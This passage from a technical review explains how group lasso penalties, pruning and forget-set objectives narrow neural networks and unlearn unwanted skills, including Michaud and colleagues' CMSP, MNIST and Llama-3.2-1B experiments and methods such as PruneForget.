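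Real neurons are easier to lose than this model suggests. A ReLU neuron's effect on the next layer depends on its in-weights multiplied by its out-weights, so when both halve, the effect falls to a quarter. As the neuron shrinks, the gradient of the wanted loss with respect to its weights shrinks too, while the penalty's gradient stays the same size. Close enough to zero, the penalty's gradient is always larger and the neuron shrinks to zero, even if it would have been worth keeping at full size. It then stays there, because the gradient of the loss is zero when the in-weights, bias and out-weights are all zero. The result of training therefore depends partly on each neuron's initial weights.

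### Landing on exactly zero

Because the pull is constant, ordinary gradient descent overshoots zero. With a learning rate of 0.1 and $\lambda=0.001$, each step moves an unused group 0.0001 towards zero. A group of length 0.00015 shrinks to 0.00005, then jumps back and forth across zero on every later step without settling there.

The classical solution is the proximal update. After an ordinary gradient step on the loss alone, with learning rate $\eta$, each group is rescaled by

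$$\theta_g\leftarrow\max\!\Big(0,\;1-\frac{\eta\lambda}{\|\theta_g\|_2}\Big)\,\theta_g.$$

This reduces the group's length by $\eta\lambda$ without changing its direction, or sets the group to exactly zero if its length is less than $\eta\lambda$. The length of the group in the example would go from 0.00015 to 0.00005 and then to 0.

Adam, the usual optimiser for neural networks, makes this harder. It divides each weight's step by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients have been, so weights in the same group effectively have different learning rates. Deleu and Bengio (2021), in *Structured Sparsity Inducing Adaptive Optimizers for Deep Learning*, worked out the matching proximal update. It has no simple formula, so every step requires solving a small equation numerically for each group. The easy alternative is to add the penalty to the loss and run Adam as usual, which leaves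 the unused groups small but not zero. *Three Operator Splitting with Subgradients, Stochastic Gradients, and Adaptive Learning Rates* (2021) compares the two approaches on a digit classifier with a group lasso penalty and reports that the methods without a proximal step produced only approximately sparse networks.

Training with ordinary Adam therefore requires a cut-off below which a group counts as zero. In experiments on handwritten digits, Michaud and colleagues deleted each neuron once its norm fell below 0.05 during training.

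Adam also weakens the effect of $\lambda$ on unused neurons. The only gradient on an unused neuron comes from the penalty, and Adam divides that gradient by its own typical size, which largely cancels $\lambda$. Each weight then moves towards zero by roughly the learning rate at every step, whether $\lambda$ is 0.001 or 0.01. A penalty on squared weights behaves similarly. *Adam Induces Implicit Weight Sparsity in Rectifier Neural Networks* (2018) describes a weight that fell from 0.2 and then oscillated around $10^{-10}$, which is effectively zero. In practice, group lasso and weight decay therefore differ less than in the table, at least for neurons that are almost never active.

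One can also avoid the corner by using a smooth penalty. In *Differentiable Sparsity via D-Gating*, Kolb, Frost and colleagues (2025) write each group of weights as a vector $\omega_g$ multiplied by a single number $\gamma_g$, and apply the penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(\|\omega_g\|^2+\gamma_g^2)$. For a given product $\omega_g\gamma_g$, this penalty is lowest when $\|\omega_g\|=|\gamma_g|$, where it equals $\lambda\|\omega_g\gamma_g\|$, the group lasso penalty on the original weights. They proved that the two problems have the same local minima, so ordinary gradient descent can approach a group lasso solution without oscillating around zero.

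### Unlearning without a forget set

No term in the objective mentions the unwanted skills, so they are lost only where nothing in the wanted data defends them.

A bilingual coding model may have a neuron that it uses only for Korean. If the training data include Korean, shrinking this neuron raises the loss, so the loss gradient opposes the penalty. If the data are all Python, the neuron has $h=0$, and the penalty shrinks it to zero at the same rate as a neuron that was never useful. Michaud and colleagues say the aim is to "clean up" circuitry that does not help predict the wanted data. Training further on Python without the penalty would leave the Korean neuron at its original norm, because a neuron that has no effect on the Python loss receives no gradient from it.

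The lack of a forget set is a disadvantage when the network uses one neuron for both skills. Suppose the loss on Korean would rise by $\tfrac{1}{2}k(r-r_0)^2$ if the neuron's norm changed from $r_0$ to $r$. The objective doesn't include $k$, so the neuron settles at $r_0-\lambda/h$ whatever $k$ is. With $h=0.01$ and $k=0.05$, its norm goes from 2 to 1.9 and the loss on Korean rises by 0.00025. Deleting the neuron would have raised it by 0.1, 400 times as much. The neuron survives because the network needs it for Python, and the network can still use it for Korean almost as well as before.

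That calculation treats the neuron as a single number. The outlook is slightly more hopeful when we consider its weights individually. The penalty pulls on weight $i$ with force $\lambda\theta_i/\|\theta_g\|_2$, which is proportional to the weight itself, so inside a surviving neuron the group lasso acts like weight decay. An out-weight that only Korean uses will fade gradually, with about a third of it left by the time a wholly unused neuron of norm 2 has vanished. However, the in-weights that Python needs stay in place, and they determine what the neuron detects. If Korean relied on the same detector, a little training on Korean could probably restore the missing connection, so the skill could end up suppressed rather than removed.

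A second weakness is that the penalty can remove wanted skills that are rarely needed. The loss is an average over $D_N$, so a neuron that matters in only a few documents has a small $h$. Suppose a neuron handles an unusual Python library, with $h=0.04$ on the 1% of files that use the library and zero on the rest. Its average is $h=0.0004$, and the penalty removes it. The objective cannot distinguish a rare wanted skill from a common unwanted one that overlaps slightly with Python.

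To address the problem of shared neurons, later objectives also use examples of the unwanted skill, for instance to set the penalty on each weight.

### Why a large norm need not mean an important neuron

After training with the penalty, it is tempting to read the norms as a ranking of importance. With ReLU neurons this can go badly wrong, because many different sets of weights compute the same function. For any positive number $\alpha$,

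$$v\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x+b)=\frac{v}{\alpha}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha w\cdot x+\alpha b).$$

Multiplying a neuron's in-weights and bias by $\alpha$ and dividing its out-weights by $\alpha$ changes nothing for the rest of the network, but it can change the neuron's group norm. For example, a neuron with an in-norm of 3 (counting the bias) and an out-norm of 1 has a group norm of $\sqrt{9+1}\approx 3.16$. Rescaling it so that both norms are $\sqrt{3}$ lowers the group norm to $\sqrt{3+3}\approx 2.45$, while rescaling it to an in-norm of 30 and an out-norm of 0.1 raises the group norm to about 30.

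This can cause any method that prunes by norm to remove the wrong weights. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) randomly rescaled trained networks without changing their outputs, then pruned the smallest weights. This removed different weights than before, and accuracy dropped sharply. Pruning by a measure that ignores such rescaling was unaffected. Without the rescaling, the two methods reached the same accuracy when they removed between 10% and 80% of the weights, so the imbalance that arises naturally may not be very harmful.

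A better measure of a ReLU neuron's strength is its in-norm multiplied by its out-norm, which rescaling leaves unchanged. *Optimal Sets and Solution Paths of ReLU Networks* (2023) ranks neurons this way. Rescaling doesn't change ablation scores either, because they depend only on what the network computes. Attribution scores also stay the same, since doubling a ReLU neuron's in-weights halves their gradients. Michaud and colleagues recomputed ablation scores for their CMSP networks after the group lasso training, which avoids the problem.

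A small group norm is a more reliable guide to a neuron's strength than a large one, because the strength (the product of the in-norm and the out-norm) can never exceed half the square of the group norm. A ReLU neuron with a group norm below the cut-off of 0.05 therefore has a strength of at most $0.05^2/2=0.00125$ and can change the next layer's input by no more than 0.00125 times the length of its own input (with the bias counted as one extra input of 1). Deleting one such neuron is almost always harmless, although the effects of deleting hundreds could add up.

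The penalty gradually removes the imbalance. Rescaling does not affect the loss, so using it to make the two norms more equal always lowers the objective. Once training has converged in a network with one hidden layer, the in-norm and out-norm of every surviving neuron must match. The group norm is then $\sqrt{2s}$, where $s$ is the neuron's strength, so a larger norm does mean a stronger neuron. Early in training, however, the penalty may fall partly because of rebalancing, which does not move or remove any skill.

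In the gated layers of language models, the rescaling symmetry is only partial. Multiplying a neuron's row of $W_{\text{up}}$ by $\alpha$ and dividing its column of $W_{\text{down}}$ by $\alpha$ leaves the output unchanged. The gate weights usually can't be rescaled this way, because their product with the input passes through a nonlinear function.

### Why the penalty gathers a skill into fewer neurons

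Because of the same symmetry, weight decay works like a group lasso on whole neurons. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) show in *PathProx* that when weight decay has balanced a neuron, $\tfrac{1}{2}(\|w\|^2+\|v\|^2)$ equals $\|w\|\,\|v\|$, which is the strength $s$. Minimising the sum of squared weights therefore amounts to minimising the sum of the neurons' strengths. *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (2023) calls this the "secret sparsity" of weight decay. In practice, according to Yang and colleagues, gradient descent with weight decay seldom finds the sparse solutions, so they designed a proximal method to reach them.

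Weight decay doesn't favour merging neurons that do the same job. Two identical neurons of strength $s$ have a total penalty of $2s$, and so does a single neuron of strength $2s$ that replaces them. Under the group lasso, the pair's penalty is $2\sqrt{2s}\approx 2.83\sqrt{s}$ and the single neuron's is $\sqrt{4s}=2\sqrt{s}$, which is 29% lower. If one of the two neurons is slightly smaller, moving strength from it to the larger one lowers the group lasso penalty without changing the function, so the smaller one tends to shrink to nothing.

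This mechanism is the reason to hope that the wanted skill will collect in components worth keeping. Weight decay can make the neurons in a group point in the same direction, as Xu and colleagues found in small ReLU networks, but it leaves many near-copies in place. The group lasso penalty falls when training keeps one copy and discards the rest. This argument applies most clearly to neurons that are already interchangeable. Merging neurons that do different jobs would raise the wanted loss, so the penalty can gather the skill only as long as it falls by more than the wanted loss rises.

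### Choosing the groups

If the groups are smaller than the components that can be pruned, the zeros end up scattered. Wen and colleagues found that an image network with more than 95% of its individual weights at zero could run barely faster than the original, or even slower, because the remaining weights were spread irregularly through the matrices.

Leaving some of a component's weights out of its group can cause another problem. If only a neuron's in-weights go to zero, its output no longer depends on the input, but it can still pass on a constant, which Wen and colleagues note acts as a bias for the next layer. If only its out-weights go to zero, the neuron has no effect and is safe to delete. Ewen and colleagues therefore group the weights applied to a component's output rather than those that produce it. This also works with nonlinear functions such as the sigmoid, which outputs 0.5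 when its input is zero. Michaud and colleagues include both in-weights and out-weights in each group.

In a network with several hidden layers, these groups overlap. A weight between two hidden neurons is an out-weight of one and an in-weight of the other, so the penalty counts it in both groups. This is sensible because the connection is useless if either neuron is removed.

When groups differ in size, a group with many weights can easily receive a large total push from small, random gradients, which helps it survive. Yuan and Lin therefore multiplied the penalty on each group by $\sqrt{p}$, where $p$ is the number of coefficients in the group, and Deleu and Bengio describe the same weighting as typical. The objective of Michaud and colleagues has no such factor. This makes no difference among the neurons of a single layer, which all have the same number of weights. It would matter if someone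 penalised neurons and residual-stream dimensions together, because a dimension's group includes weights from every layer and is far larger.

### Choosing the penalty strength

In the one-number model a neuron survives if $hr_0>\lambda$, so raising $\lambda$ removes neurons in order of usefulness, starting with the least useful. If $\lambda$ is too low, neurons that help the wanted skill only slightly remain, and so do any unwanted skills that share them. If $\lambda$ is too high, the wanted skill suffers. Michaud and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.001 for CMSP, between 0.001 and 0.008 for handwritten digits, and between 0.0003 and 0.001 for Llama-3.2-1B. They describe the method as highly sensitive to such settings on the digits.

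Statisticians usually choose the strength of a lasso by cross-validation, which means trying many values and keeping the one that predicts held-out data best. Tibshirani tried 15 values with five splits of the data, which required 75 fits. That many fits takes little compute for a regression but a great deal for a language model. Cross-validation on the wanted data also measures only how well the wanted skill has survived, not how much of the unwanted ones is left. Tuning $\lambda$ for unlearning therefore requires at least some unwanted examples for testing, even though the training itself uses none.

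A high $\lambda$ also weakens the neurons it keeps. In the worked example, the important neuron ends at 1.9 instead of 2, and with $\lambda=0.01$ it would end at 1. Deleu and Bengio consider a penalty that levels off for large groups, so it stops shrinking neurons that are clearly in use. Michaud and colleagues used a simpler method on the handwritten digits, keeping the penalty on until the number of neurons fell below a target, then removing it and continuing training. This let the surviving neurons grow back to whatever size the wanted skill required.

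## What the group lasso achieved in small networks and in a language model

Michaud and colleagues tested the group lasso on CMSP networks, on a classifier of handwritten digits and on Llama-3.2-1B. In the CMSP networks, the penalty removed the unwanted skill and made pruning easier. The penalty also made the language model easier to prune, but pruning without it and then retraining seemed more efficient. The researchers measured the effect on an unwanted skill only in the CMSP experiment.

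### The toy task

The CMSP networks had learned two unrelated skill trees, and pruning them for {0,1,2} often left {3,4,5} easy to recover. Michaud and colleagues trained these networks on {0,1,2} alone for another 10,000 steps, with 2,000 samples per step and $\lambda=0.001$. They then measured the ablation scores again and pruned from the lowest score upwards.

A plot showed that the network's connections had gone from dense to sparse. The network could now be pruned more heavily than before while staying accurate on {0,1,2}. Michaud and colleagues could not recover the {3,4,5} skill at any level of pruning, even a light one, so the penalised training seems to have destroyed it, rather than the pruning.

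Each round of retraining after pruning lasted 1,000 steps of 5,000 samples, too few to learn a composite subtask from scratch. The regularised network did no better on {3,4,5} than would be expected of a network that had never learned it, which is consistent with removal. But the test was too short to show how complete the removal was. If a new network needed 100,000 steps to learn the subtask and the regularised one needed 2,000, both would still fail after 1,000.

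In a separate experiment, Michaud and colleagues tested how hard a composite is to learn alone. They used a larger version of CMSP with four atomic subtasks of four bits each, so the composite depends on 16 bits. They trained 40 networks with two hidden layers on all five subtasks, and 27 learned the composite within 2 billion samples, typically within 200 million. None of 40 networks trained on the composite alone learned it. Without the four small parities to build on, a network has to find the 16-bit parity directly.

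If the mechanisms for {3}, {4} and {5} had survived the penalty, the network would have had a head start in relearning {3,4,5}. Its failure to relearn the composite hints that they were lost too, although Michaud and colleagues give pruning results only for the two composites. The experiment also supports narrowing a general network instead of training a narrow one from scratch. However, Michaud and colleagues warn that the task is fairly contrived and that many specialised systems learn well from narrow data. Self-driving cars, for instance, don't need to train on a broad collection of text.

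CMSP suits the penalty about as well as any task could. The two trees use different task bits, and in the wanted data the control bits for 0, 1 and 2 are always on and the other three are always off. A network trained on such data can therefore do its task without reading the control bits or any of the nine task bits that determine {3,4,5}. The penalty can remove those connections without hurting performance on the wanted data, and without them the network cannot compute the unwanted parity. Python files are less cleanly separated from other subjects, since programmers write comments in English and programs about cooking or chemistry.

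Michaud and colleagues don't report a control trained on {0,1,2} for the same 10,000 steps without the penalty, so the extra training alone may account for some of the forgetting. They ran the group lasso on networks of five widths with five seeds each, but show pruning curves after the penalty for only one network. The networks had differed greatly in how entangled their skills were before the penalty, so it would be useful to know whether all of them lost {3,4,5}.

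Related work on other small networks also links sparsity to separate skills. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) trains networks of 300 units on five rules for calculating with binary sequences, under a lasso penalty of varying strength. For addition, multiplication, squaring and a composite rule, it finds the weights each one needs and sets all the others to zero. It then tests whether the resulting parts can together carry out the composite rule without retraining. The penalty applies to single weights, so the parts are scattered sets of weights that an engineer could not delete as whole neurons. The networks also train on all the rules at once, and nothing in the training pushes them to forget any.

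### Handwritten digits

The next experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, with recognition of the even digits as the wanted skill. The starting network had two hidden layers of 1,200 neurons each and classified 98.7% of the test images correctly. Michaud and colleagues compared four ways to get a small network that recognises even digits:

- Train a small network from scratch on even digits.
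- Distil the large network into a small one, using even digits.
- Train the large network on even digits with the group lasso, delete neurons as their norms fall below 0.05, and finish the training without the penalty.
- Delete the neurons of the large network with the lowest attribution scores all at once, then do recovery training.

For distillation, they divided the networks' raw scores by 20 before turning them into probabilities. This evens out the probabilities, so the student can learn, for example, that the teacher assigns some probability to 9 when shown a particular 4.

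Every method had to reach 97% accuracy on the test set. The experiment compared the number of neurons left with the number of training examples used, averaging each result over ten runs. For a network of a given size, both pruning methods needed fewer examples than distillation or training from scratch, and this advantage was clearest for larger networks. Distillation and training from scratch could not reliably reach 97% with fewer than 25 hidden neurons, while aggressive pruning could still reach it with somewhat fewer than 25.

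These results support starting from a trained network more than they support using the penalty. Michaud and colleagues do not claim that the group lasso beat pruning by attribution score, and the group lasso's results depended heavily on the settings. Often the best approach was to prune quickly, let the accuracy fall, and then recover it by training without the penalty.

That schedule is close to ordinary pruning followed by recovery training. The penalty has little time to move the skill into the neurons that will survive, so they must learn most of it during the unpenalised training afterwards. On MNIST, the group lasso may have served mainly as another way to choose which neurons to delete.

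Nobody tested the small networks on odd digits. Accuracy alone would have revealed little, because a classifier trained only on even digits learns never to answer "3" or "7". Its accuracy on odd digits could drop to zero through a change in the last layer, with every earlier neuron intact. A 3 and an 8 also share many strokes, so the neurons that detect those strokes are probably useful for both. Testing whether the pruned network had lost the ability to recognise odd digits would require retraining it on them and comparing it with a new network of the same size.

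### Python in Llama-3.2-1B

For the language model, the wanted data were Python files, and the penalty applied to the neurons in the feed-forward layers. The *Narrow AI* page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, which holds the models and data from these experiments, lists three runs of 70,000 steps each, labelled light ($\lambda=0.0003$), moderate ($0.0005$) and strong ($0.001$). Each batch contained 18 documents, cut off at 512 tokens.

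Michaud and colleagues then deleted more and more neurons, in order of attribution score, and measured the loss on Python. In the original model the loss rose quickly even when they deleted relatively few. After training with the penalty, the loss was slightly higher but rose more slowly as they deleted neurons. The penalty had therefore made the model less dependent on its low-scoring neurons, as intended. This result doesn't show whether the penalty moved the skill out of those neurons or the model simply learned to work without them.

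They next pruned the three models, deleting 30%, 63% and 80% of their neurons, and then gave them recovery training. The figure caption pairs 30% with $\lambda=0.0005$ and 63% with $\lambda=0.0003$, but a stronger penalty should allow more pruning, so these two values are probably swapped. The strongest penalty, $\lambda=0.001$, goes with 80%.

Recovery training restored the lost performance in all three models and worked just as well in a model trained without the penalty, which left little reason to use the penalty. Each group lasso run took three days on an A100, a data-centre GPU, and each recovery run took one day. Michaud and colleagues judged pruning without the penalty, followed by recovery training, more efficient overall and used it for the rest of their language-model experiments.

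The comparison tested compression. It measured how efficiently each method produces a small model that predicts Python well, but not whether that model forgets anything else. On CMSP, too, plain pruning with recovery training could preserve the wanted skill. The penalty's main advantage there was that {3,4,5} did not come back, and the Llama experiment included no measurement that could have shown a similar advantage.

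The penalty may also have been too weak for a network of this size. A feed-forward neuron in Llama-3.2-1B has 6,144 weights, made up of two sets of 2,048 in-weights and one set of 2,048 out-weights. With $\lambda=0.001$, the size of the penalty's gradient on a typical weight is about $0.001/\sqrt{6144}\approx 0.000013$. The gradients from Python documents may well vary by more than that from one batch to the next, in which case an optimiser such as Adam would shrink even a useless neuron slowly. Yuan and Lin's correction for group size would have made the penalty about 78 times stronger. Michaud and colleagues say that they did not adjust their settings for model size in the language-model experiments and that better results are probably achievable.

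Regularising before pruning has worked better elsewhere. *DReSS* (2025) describes a method that uses a small amount of data to regularise components before pruning them, so that important information moves to the rest of the model. In tests on models including Llama 2 and Llama 3, it performed about as well without recovery training as earlier methods. Michaud and colleagues also found that a regularised model loses less performance when pruned. However, they then allowed a full day of recovery training, long enough for the unregularised model to catch up, whereas DReSS is designed to avoid recovery training. DReSS is also meant to preserve general language ability, so its success is not evidence about unlearning.

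### Pruning compared with distillation

Michaud and colleagues then dropped the penalty and compared plain pruning with the two ways of training a small Python model from random weights. All the networks used the Llama 3 architecture.

| Method | Starting weights | Sizes tried | Training on Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | Random | Nine, from 23 million to 1.6 billion parameters | Predict the next token |
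| Distillation | Random | The same nine | Match the output probabilities of Llama-3.1-8B |
| Pruning and recovery | Llama-3.2-1B | Six, with 50–95% of neurons and 50–90% of residual-stream dimensions deleted | Predict the next token |

Michaud and colleagues compared the methods by how much Python data each needed to bring a network of a given size to a given loss. Pruning needed far less data than either alternative, though they call this finding tentative. It matches their result on MNIST, where the network was about 500 times smaller.

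The comparison leaves out the vast amount of text that Meta used to train Llama-3.2-1B. This is fair for someone who can download the model for free, and Michaud and colleagues state that pruning is more efficient if one already has a general model. But the pruned network had already learned some code and English, while the distilled one had to learn both from Python files. A student model with some general training might have done much better. Michaud and colleagues cite work by Turc and colleagues showing that such training substantially improves distillation. Some of Michaud and colleagues' distillation runs also failed, so there is less evidence on distillation than the table suggests.

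Distillation might be worth the extra training when safety is the goal. Lee and colleagues' bilingual model relearned Korean quickly, but their student model, which started from random weights, did not. A pruned model keeps some of the original weights and may keep some of the unwanted skills with them. Michaud and colleagues compared the methods only on size, data and Python loss, so the ranking could change if removing unwanted skills mattered most.

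### Random pruning

To check the attribution scores, Michaud and colleagues also pruned Llama-3.2-1B at random. In the case they describe in most detail, they deleted half of the neurons and a fifth of the residual-stream dimensions from each of two copies of the model. In one copy they deleted the components with the lowest attribution scores, calculated from 1,024 Python documents, and in the other they chose the components at random.

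The model pruned by score did better at first, but recovery training removed this advantage. After 5,365 steps, the score-pruned model had returned to the original model's loss of about 1.3, and the randomly pruned model was at 1.301. Michaud and colleagues link this to the nonlocality of skills. They suggest that the model has no separate sets of "Python" and "non-Python" neurons, or at least none that attribution scores can find.

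In the residual stream, attribution scores had almost no correlation (0.05) with the measured effects of deletion, so choosing dimensions by score was hardly different from choosing them at random. The two methods would have performed about equally even if the Python skill had occupied its own dimensions.

The correlation for neurons was 0.80, which makes the comparison more meaningful. But the scores measure the effect of deleting one neuron at a time, while the experiment deleted half of them at once, including any that could substitute for each other. This run also deleted neurons and dimensions together, so its results don't show how much the choice of neurons alone mattered.

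The early gap between the two models is evidence of some localisation, because the scores would have given no advantage at any stage if every neuron had mattered equally to Python. The later convergence shows that recovery training can make up for a worse choice of neurons, which could happen for reasons unrelated to how skills are arranged. *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* (2025) finds something similar in general-purpose compression, where the aim is not to separate skills. When the remaining weights are adjusted after pruning so that each part of the model reproduces its original outputs, the advantage of sophisticated pruning criteria shrinks as models get larger.

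A more direct test would compare the two pruned models on text other than Python. Suppose half the neurons served Python and the other half served everything else. Pruning by score would delete the second half, while random pruning would delete some of each. After recovery training, the models might be equally good at Python, but the one pruned by score should be much worse at everything else. If both were equally bad at everything else, the case for nonlocality would be stronger.

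Random deletion is also much riskier in some parts of a model than in others. Removing one of the universal heads that Bair and colleagues found in Llama-3.2-3B lowered the score on Python problems from 46.2% to zero and on school maths from 65.7% to 1.3%. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) compares random pruning of attention heads with pruning guided by a language task. Random pruning raised GPT-2-XL's perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) on Wikipedia text from 10 to 147, while guided pruning largely preserved performance on the task that guided it. Michaud and colleagues deleted no whole heads, so their random choices could not remove a universal head. A new experiment would be needed to show that their near-tie between random and scored pruning also holds for heads.

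### Skills outside the wanted data

In the May 2025 version of their paper, Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that it would be more complete if they had evaluated the MNIST and Llama models outside the narrow distribution. Their evidence that the group lasso unlearns a skill therefore comes entirely from CMSP. For Llama-3.2-1B, they showed that a smaller model can still predict Python, but not that it has unlearned Korean or Roman history.

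Removing much of a network does not guarantee forgetting. Martra pruned feed-forward neurons in Llama-3.2-1B and 3B according to the size of their weights. Scores on general knowledge and school maths fell, as expected. But scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, rose by 46% to 75%, and multi-step reasoning held up well. A model narrowed to Python could likewise keep, or even improve, some ability that nobody tested.

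A useful test must also avoid the opposite error of mistaking general damage for selective forgetting. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) measures six capabilities in small models after deleting whole blocks (each an attention layer with its feed-forward layer). Removing four of the 16 blocks of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct left five of the six capabilities at chance level, so the study removed only two. The pruned models that Michaud and colleagues compared with distillation had lost at least half their neurons and half their residual-stream dimensions. If tested immediately after pruning, they might have failed at nearly everything, including Python. Testing them is informative after recovery training, when the Python skill has returned and other skills may have returned with it.

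The wanted and unwanted skills also need to be measured together. *Pruning General Large Language Models into Customized Expert Models* (2025) tests Llama-3-8B on general tasks and on multilingual tasks, which represent the target skill. Under LLM-Pruner, an existing pruning method, the general average fell from 64.1 to 17.7 and the target average from 38.4 to 11.8. Both fell by about 70%, so the pruning shrank the model without specialising it. SliceGPT, another such method, harmed the target skill proportionally more than the general ones. Either result could have been mistaken for successful unlearning if only the general scores had been measured.

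How selectively a skill can be removed probably depends on the skill. Across 24 tasks, *SCALPEL* (2026) tries to remove one capability at a time from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct by training a small change to its weights. Removing translation lowered accuracy on it from 82.5% to 57.5%, while perplexity on general text stayed at about 11. Removing language generation lowered accuracy on that task by a similar amount, from 100% to 77.8%, but perplexity rose to about 51. *SCALPEL* attributes such damage to the broad, shared circuitry that generation relies on. Writing Python is also generation, so a model that keeps that skill may have to keep much of the circuitry for writing other things, whatever penalty it trains under.

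Even a large drop on other tasks would not show whether the skills had been removed or only suppressed. The closest comparison is the exclusive unlearning method of Sasaki and colleagues, whose medical models regained harmful abilities after a little further training. They did not use a sparsity penalty or delete components, so the group lasso could do better. Testing this would require repeating their retraining test on a version of Llama narrowed with the group lasso.

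No such test seems to have appeared by late 2026, nor any replication of the group lasso experiments. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) introduces a successor to the toy task, a hierarchical parity task for studying how networks acquire skills over time. In CMSP, a composite label is the parity of a larger set of bits, so a network can in principle ignore the hierarchy. The newer task combines small parities with NAND, a logical operation that gives 0 only when both inputs are 1. The order of combination then usually matters, and the label is no longer the parity of one larger set of bits. Nobody appears to have applied the group lasso to this task, but doing so would show whether the penalty can keep a skill that actually depends on simpler ones.

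## Objectives that also use examples of the unwanted skill

The group lasso shrinks a neuron according to how much Python performance depends on it, regardless of how much Korean performance does. A forget set, here a sample of Korean text, can be used to estimate the Korean dependence (the number $k$) during training. The penalty can then be strongest for neurons that matter more for Korean than for Python, and an extra term can directly reward poor predictions of Korean.

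Many objectives of this kind fit the pattern

$$\mathbb{E}_{D_R}[L]+\alpha\,F(\theta;D_F)+\lambda\sum_{g\in G}c_g\,P(\theta_g).$$

The first term is the loss on the retain set $D_R$. The forget term $F$ falls as the network gets worse on the forget set $D_F$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of $F$. $P$ is a sparsity penalty, and $c_g$ sets how strongly it applies to group $g$. The objective is the plain group lasso when $\alpha=0$, every $c_g=1$ and $P$ is the L2 norm.

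Suppose that $F$ is simply minus the loss on Korean. For one neuron, training then minimises

$$\tfrac12 h(r-r_0)^2-\tfrac12\alpha k(r-r_0)^2+\lambda r.$$

The forget term has the same effect as making Python depend less on the neuron, with $h$ replaced by $h-\alpha k$. With $r_0=2$, $\lambda=0.001$, $h=0.01$ and $k=0.05$ as before, the neuron's norm is 1.9 without a forget term, 1.8 when $\alpha=0.1$, 1.5 when $\alpha=0.16$, and zero when $\alpha$ reaches 0.19. At that point, a neuron with the same $k$ that Python depends on five times as much still has a norm of 1.975. Without a forget term, multiplying the penalty on the shared neuron alone by 20 would also remove it. Either way, removing the neuron raises the Korean loss by 0.1 but also raises the Python loss by 0.02.

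### Sparsity-aware unlearning

Sparsity penalties came into unlearning through research on erasing training examples. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning*, start from a trained network and minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{D_R}[L]+\gamma\|\theta\|_1,$$

where $\|\theta\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of all the weights and $\gamma$ is the strength of the penalty. There is no forget term. The forget set matters only because training leaves it out, so this objective is a close relative of the one Michaud and colleagues used two years later. The main difference is that the penalty acts on single weights instead of whole groups.

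The main tests used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and an image network called ResNet-18. Training briefly on nine classes without a penalty raised the network's error on the tenth to only 22.5%, compared with 100% for a network retrained from scratch without that class. Jia and colleagues report that adding the penalty raised the error by another 77 points, which almost closed the gap.

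The results also depended on how the penalty's strength changed during training. When the task was to forget a random 10% of the images, a constant penalty lowered test accuracy to 87.3%, compared with 94.4% for a retrained network. A growing penalty gave 90.6%, and a fading one gave 91.3%. The fading penalty also came closest to the retrained network's error on the forgotten images. Michaud and colleagues used a similar schedule on handwritten digits.

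One of the experiments comes closer to removing a skill. Jia and colleagues planted a backdoor by adding a small patch and a false label to 10% of the training images, so that the network gave the false label whenever the patch appeared. When they trained the network with the penalty, it lost most of this behaviour and largely kept its accuracy on normal images.

Jia and colleagues also tried pruning the network first and unlearning afterwards. Removing 95% of the weights before the brief training on nine classes raised the error on the tenth from 22.5% to 73.6%. But iterative pruning, which alternates pruning with training on all the data, gave no such benefit, and unlearning got worse as the network got sparser. They attribute this to the method's heavy reliance on the training data, including the examples to be forgotten.

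Pruning a language model before unlearning may be a bad idea. In *Sparsity-Aware Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Wang, Tong and colleagues (2026) found that unlearning is substantially less effective on models that have already been pruned. They attribute this to existing methods needing to update all the parameters, when pruning has fixed many of them at zero.

### Why the forget term needs a limit

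A forget term equal to minus the loss has no lowest value. In the one-neuron example, raising $\alpha$ to 0.3 makes $\alpha k=0.015$ exceed $h=0.01$. If the neuron's norm then drifts above 2.2, it grows forever. Predictions of both Korean and Python get worse as the norm grows, but those of Korean get worse faster, so the objective keeps falling.

The usual loss function adds to the problem. If the network gives the correct answer a probability of $p$, the gradient of the loss with respect to its raw score for that answer has size $1-p$. In ordinary training, this gradient therefore shrinks as $p$ approaches 1. Gradient ascent raises the loss instead of lowering it, so the gradient is small while the skill is intact and largest when $p$ is near zero. By then the network is already useless at the task, but the updates continue, and they also alter weights that the wanted skill needs.

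It is sensible to stop raising the loss on the unwanted examples once it reaches the loss of a network that guesses. With ten classes, guessing gives each class a probability of one tenth and a loss of $\ln 10\approx 2.30$. A loss above this reflects more confidence in wrong answers rather than less skill.

Tai, Zheng and Yeh (2026), in *PruneForget*, build this limit into a method for unlearning and pruning image networks. For classifiers, they multiply the forget term by

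$$\zeta=\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{\ell_{\max}-L(D_F)}{\ell_{\max}},\,0,\,1\right),$$

where $\ell_{\max}$ is the loss from guessing and "clip" keeps the result between 0 and 1. On CIFAR-10, the factor is 0.78 when the loss on the forget set is 0.5, and 0.13 when it is 2.0. Once the loss reaches 2.30, the forget term switches off for good.

For image generators, Tai and colleagues stop the forget term once the network's output on the unwanted class is far enough from its original target. This limit kept image quality on the other classes close to that of a retrained generator, as measured by FID, a score of how much generated images differ from real ones. The two generators' scores differed by 0.13 after forgetting cats and 0.04 after forgetting horses, compared with 6.64 and 8.41 without the limit.

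A limit on the average loss can still let the loss on some examples rise far above the level of guessing while the network handles others well. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) avoids this in language models with a forget loss whose gradient is exactly zero for any token the model is already uncertain enough about. The method also repairs damage to the retained skills before each forgetting step, and permanently strengthens their protection whenever performance on them falls too far. It stayed stable through four successive rounds of unlearning on a set of news articles, where the best competing method collapsed. Because the method combines several safeguards, this result doesn't show how much the per-token limit contributed.

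### How PruneForget scores and removes components

PruneForget uses the forget set at every stage of pruning. It begins by giving each group a sensitivity score:

$$S_g=\sqrt{\frac{\|\nabla_{\theta_g}L_{\text{uni}}(D_F)\|_2^2}{\|\nabla_{\theta_g}L(D_R)\|_2^2+\epsilon}}.$$

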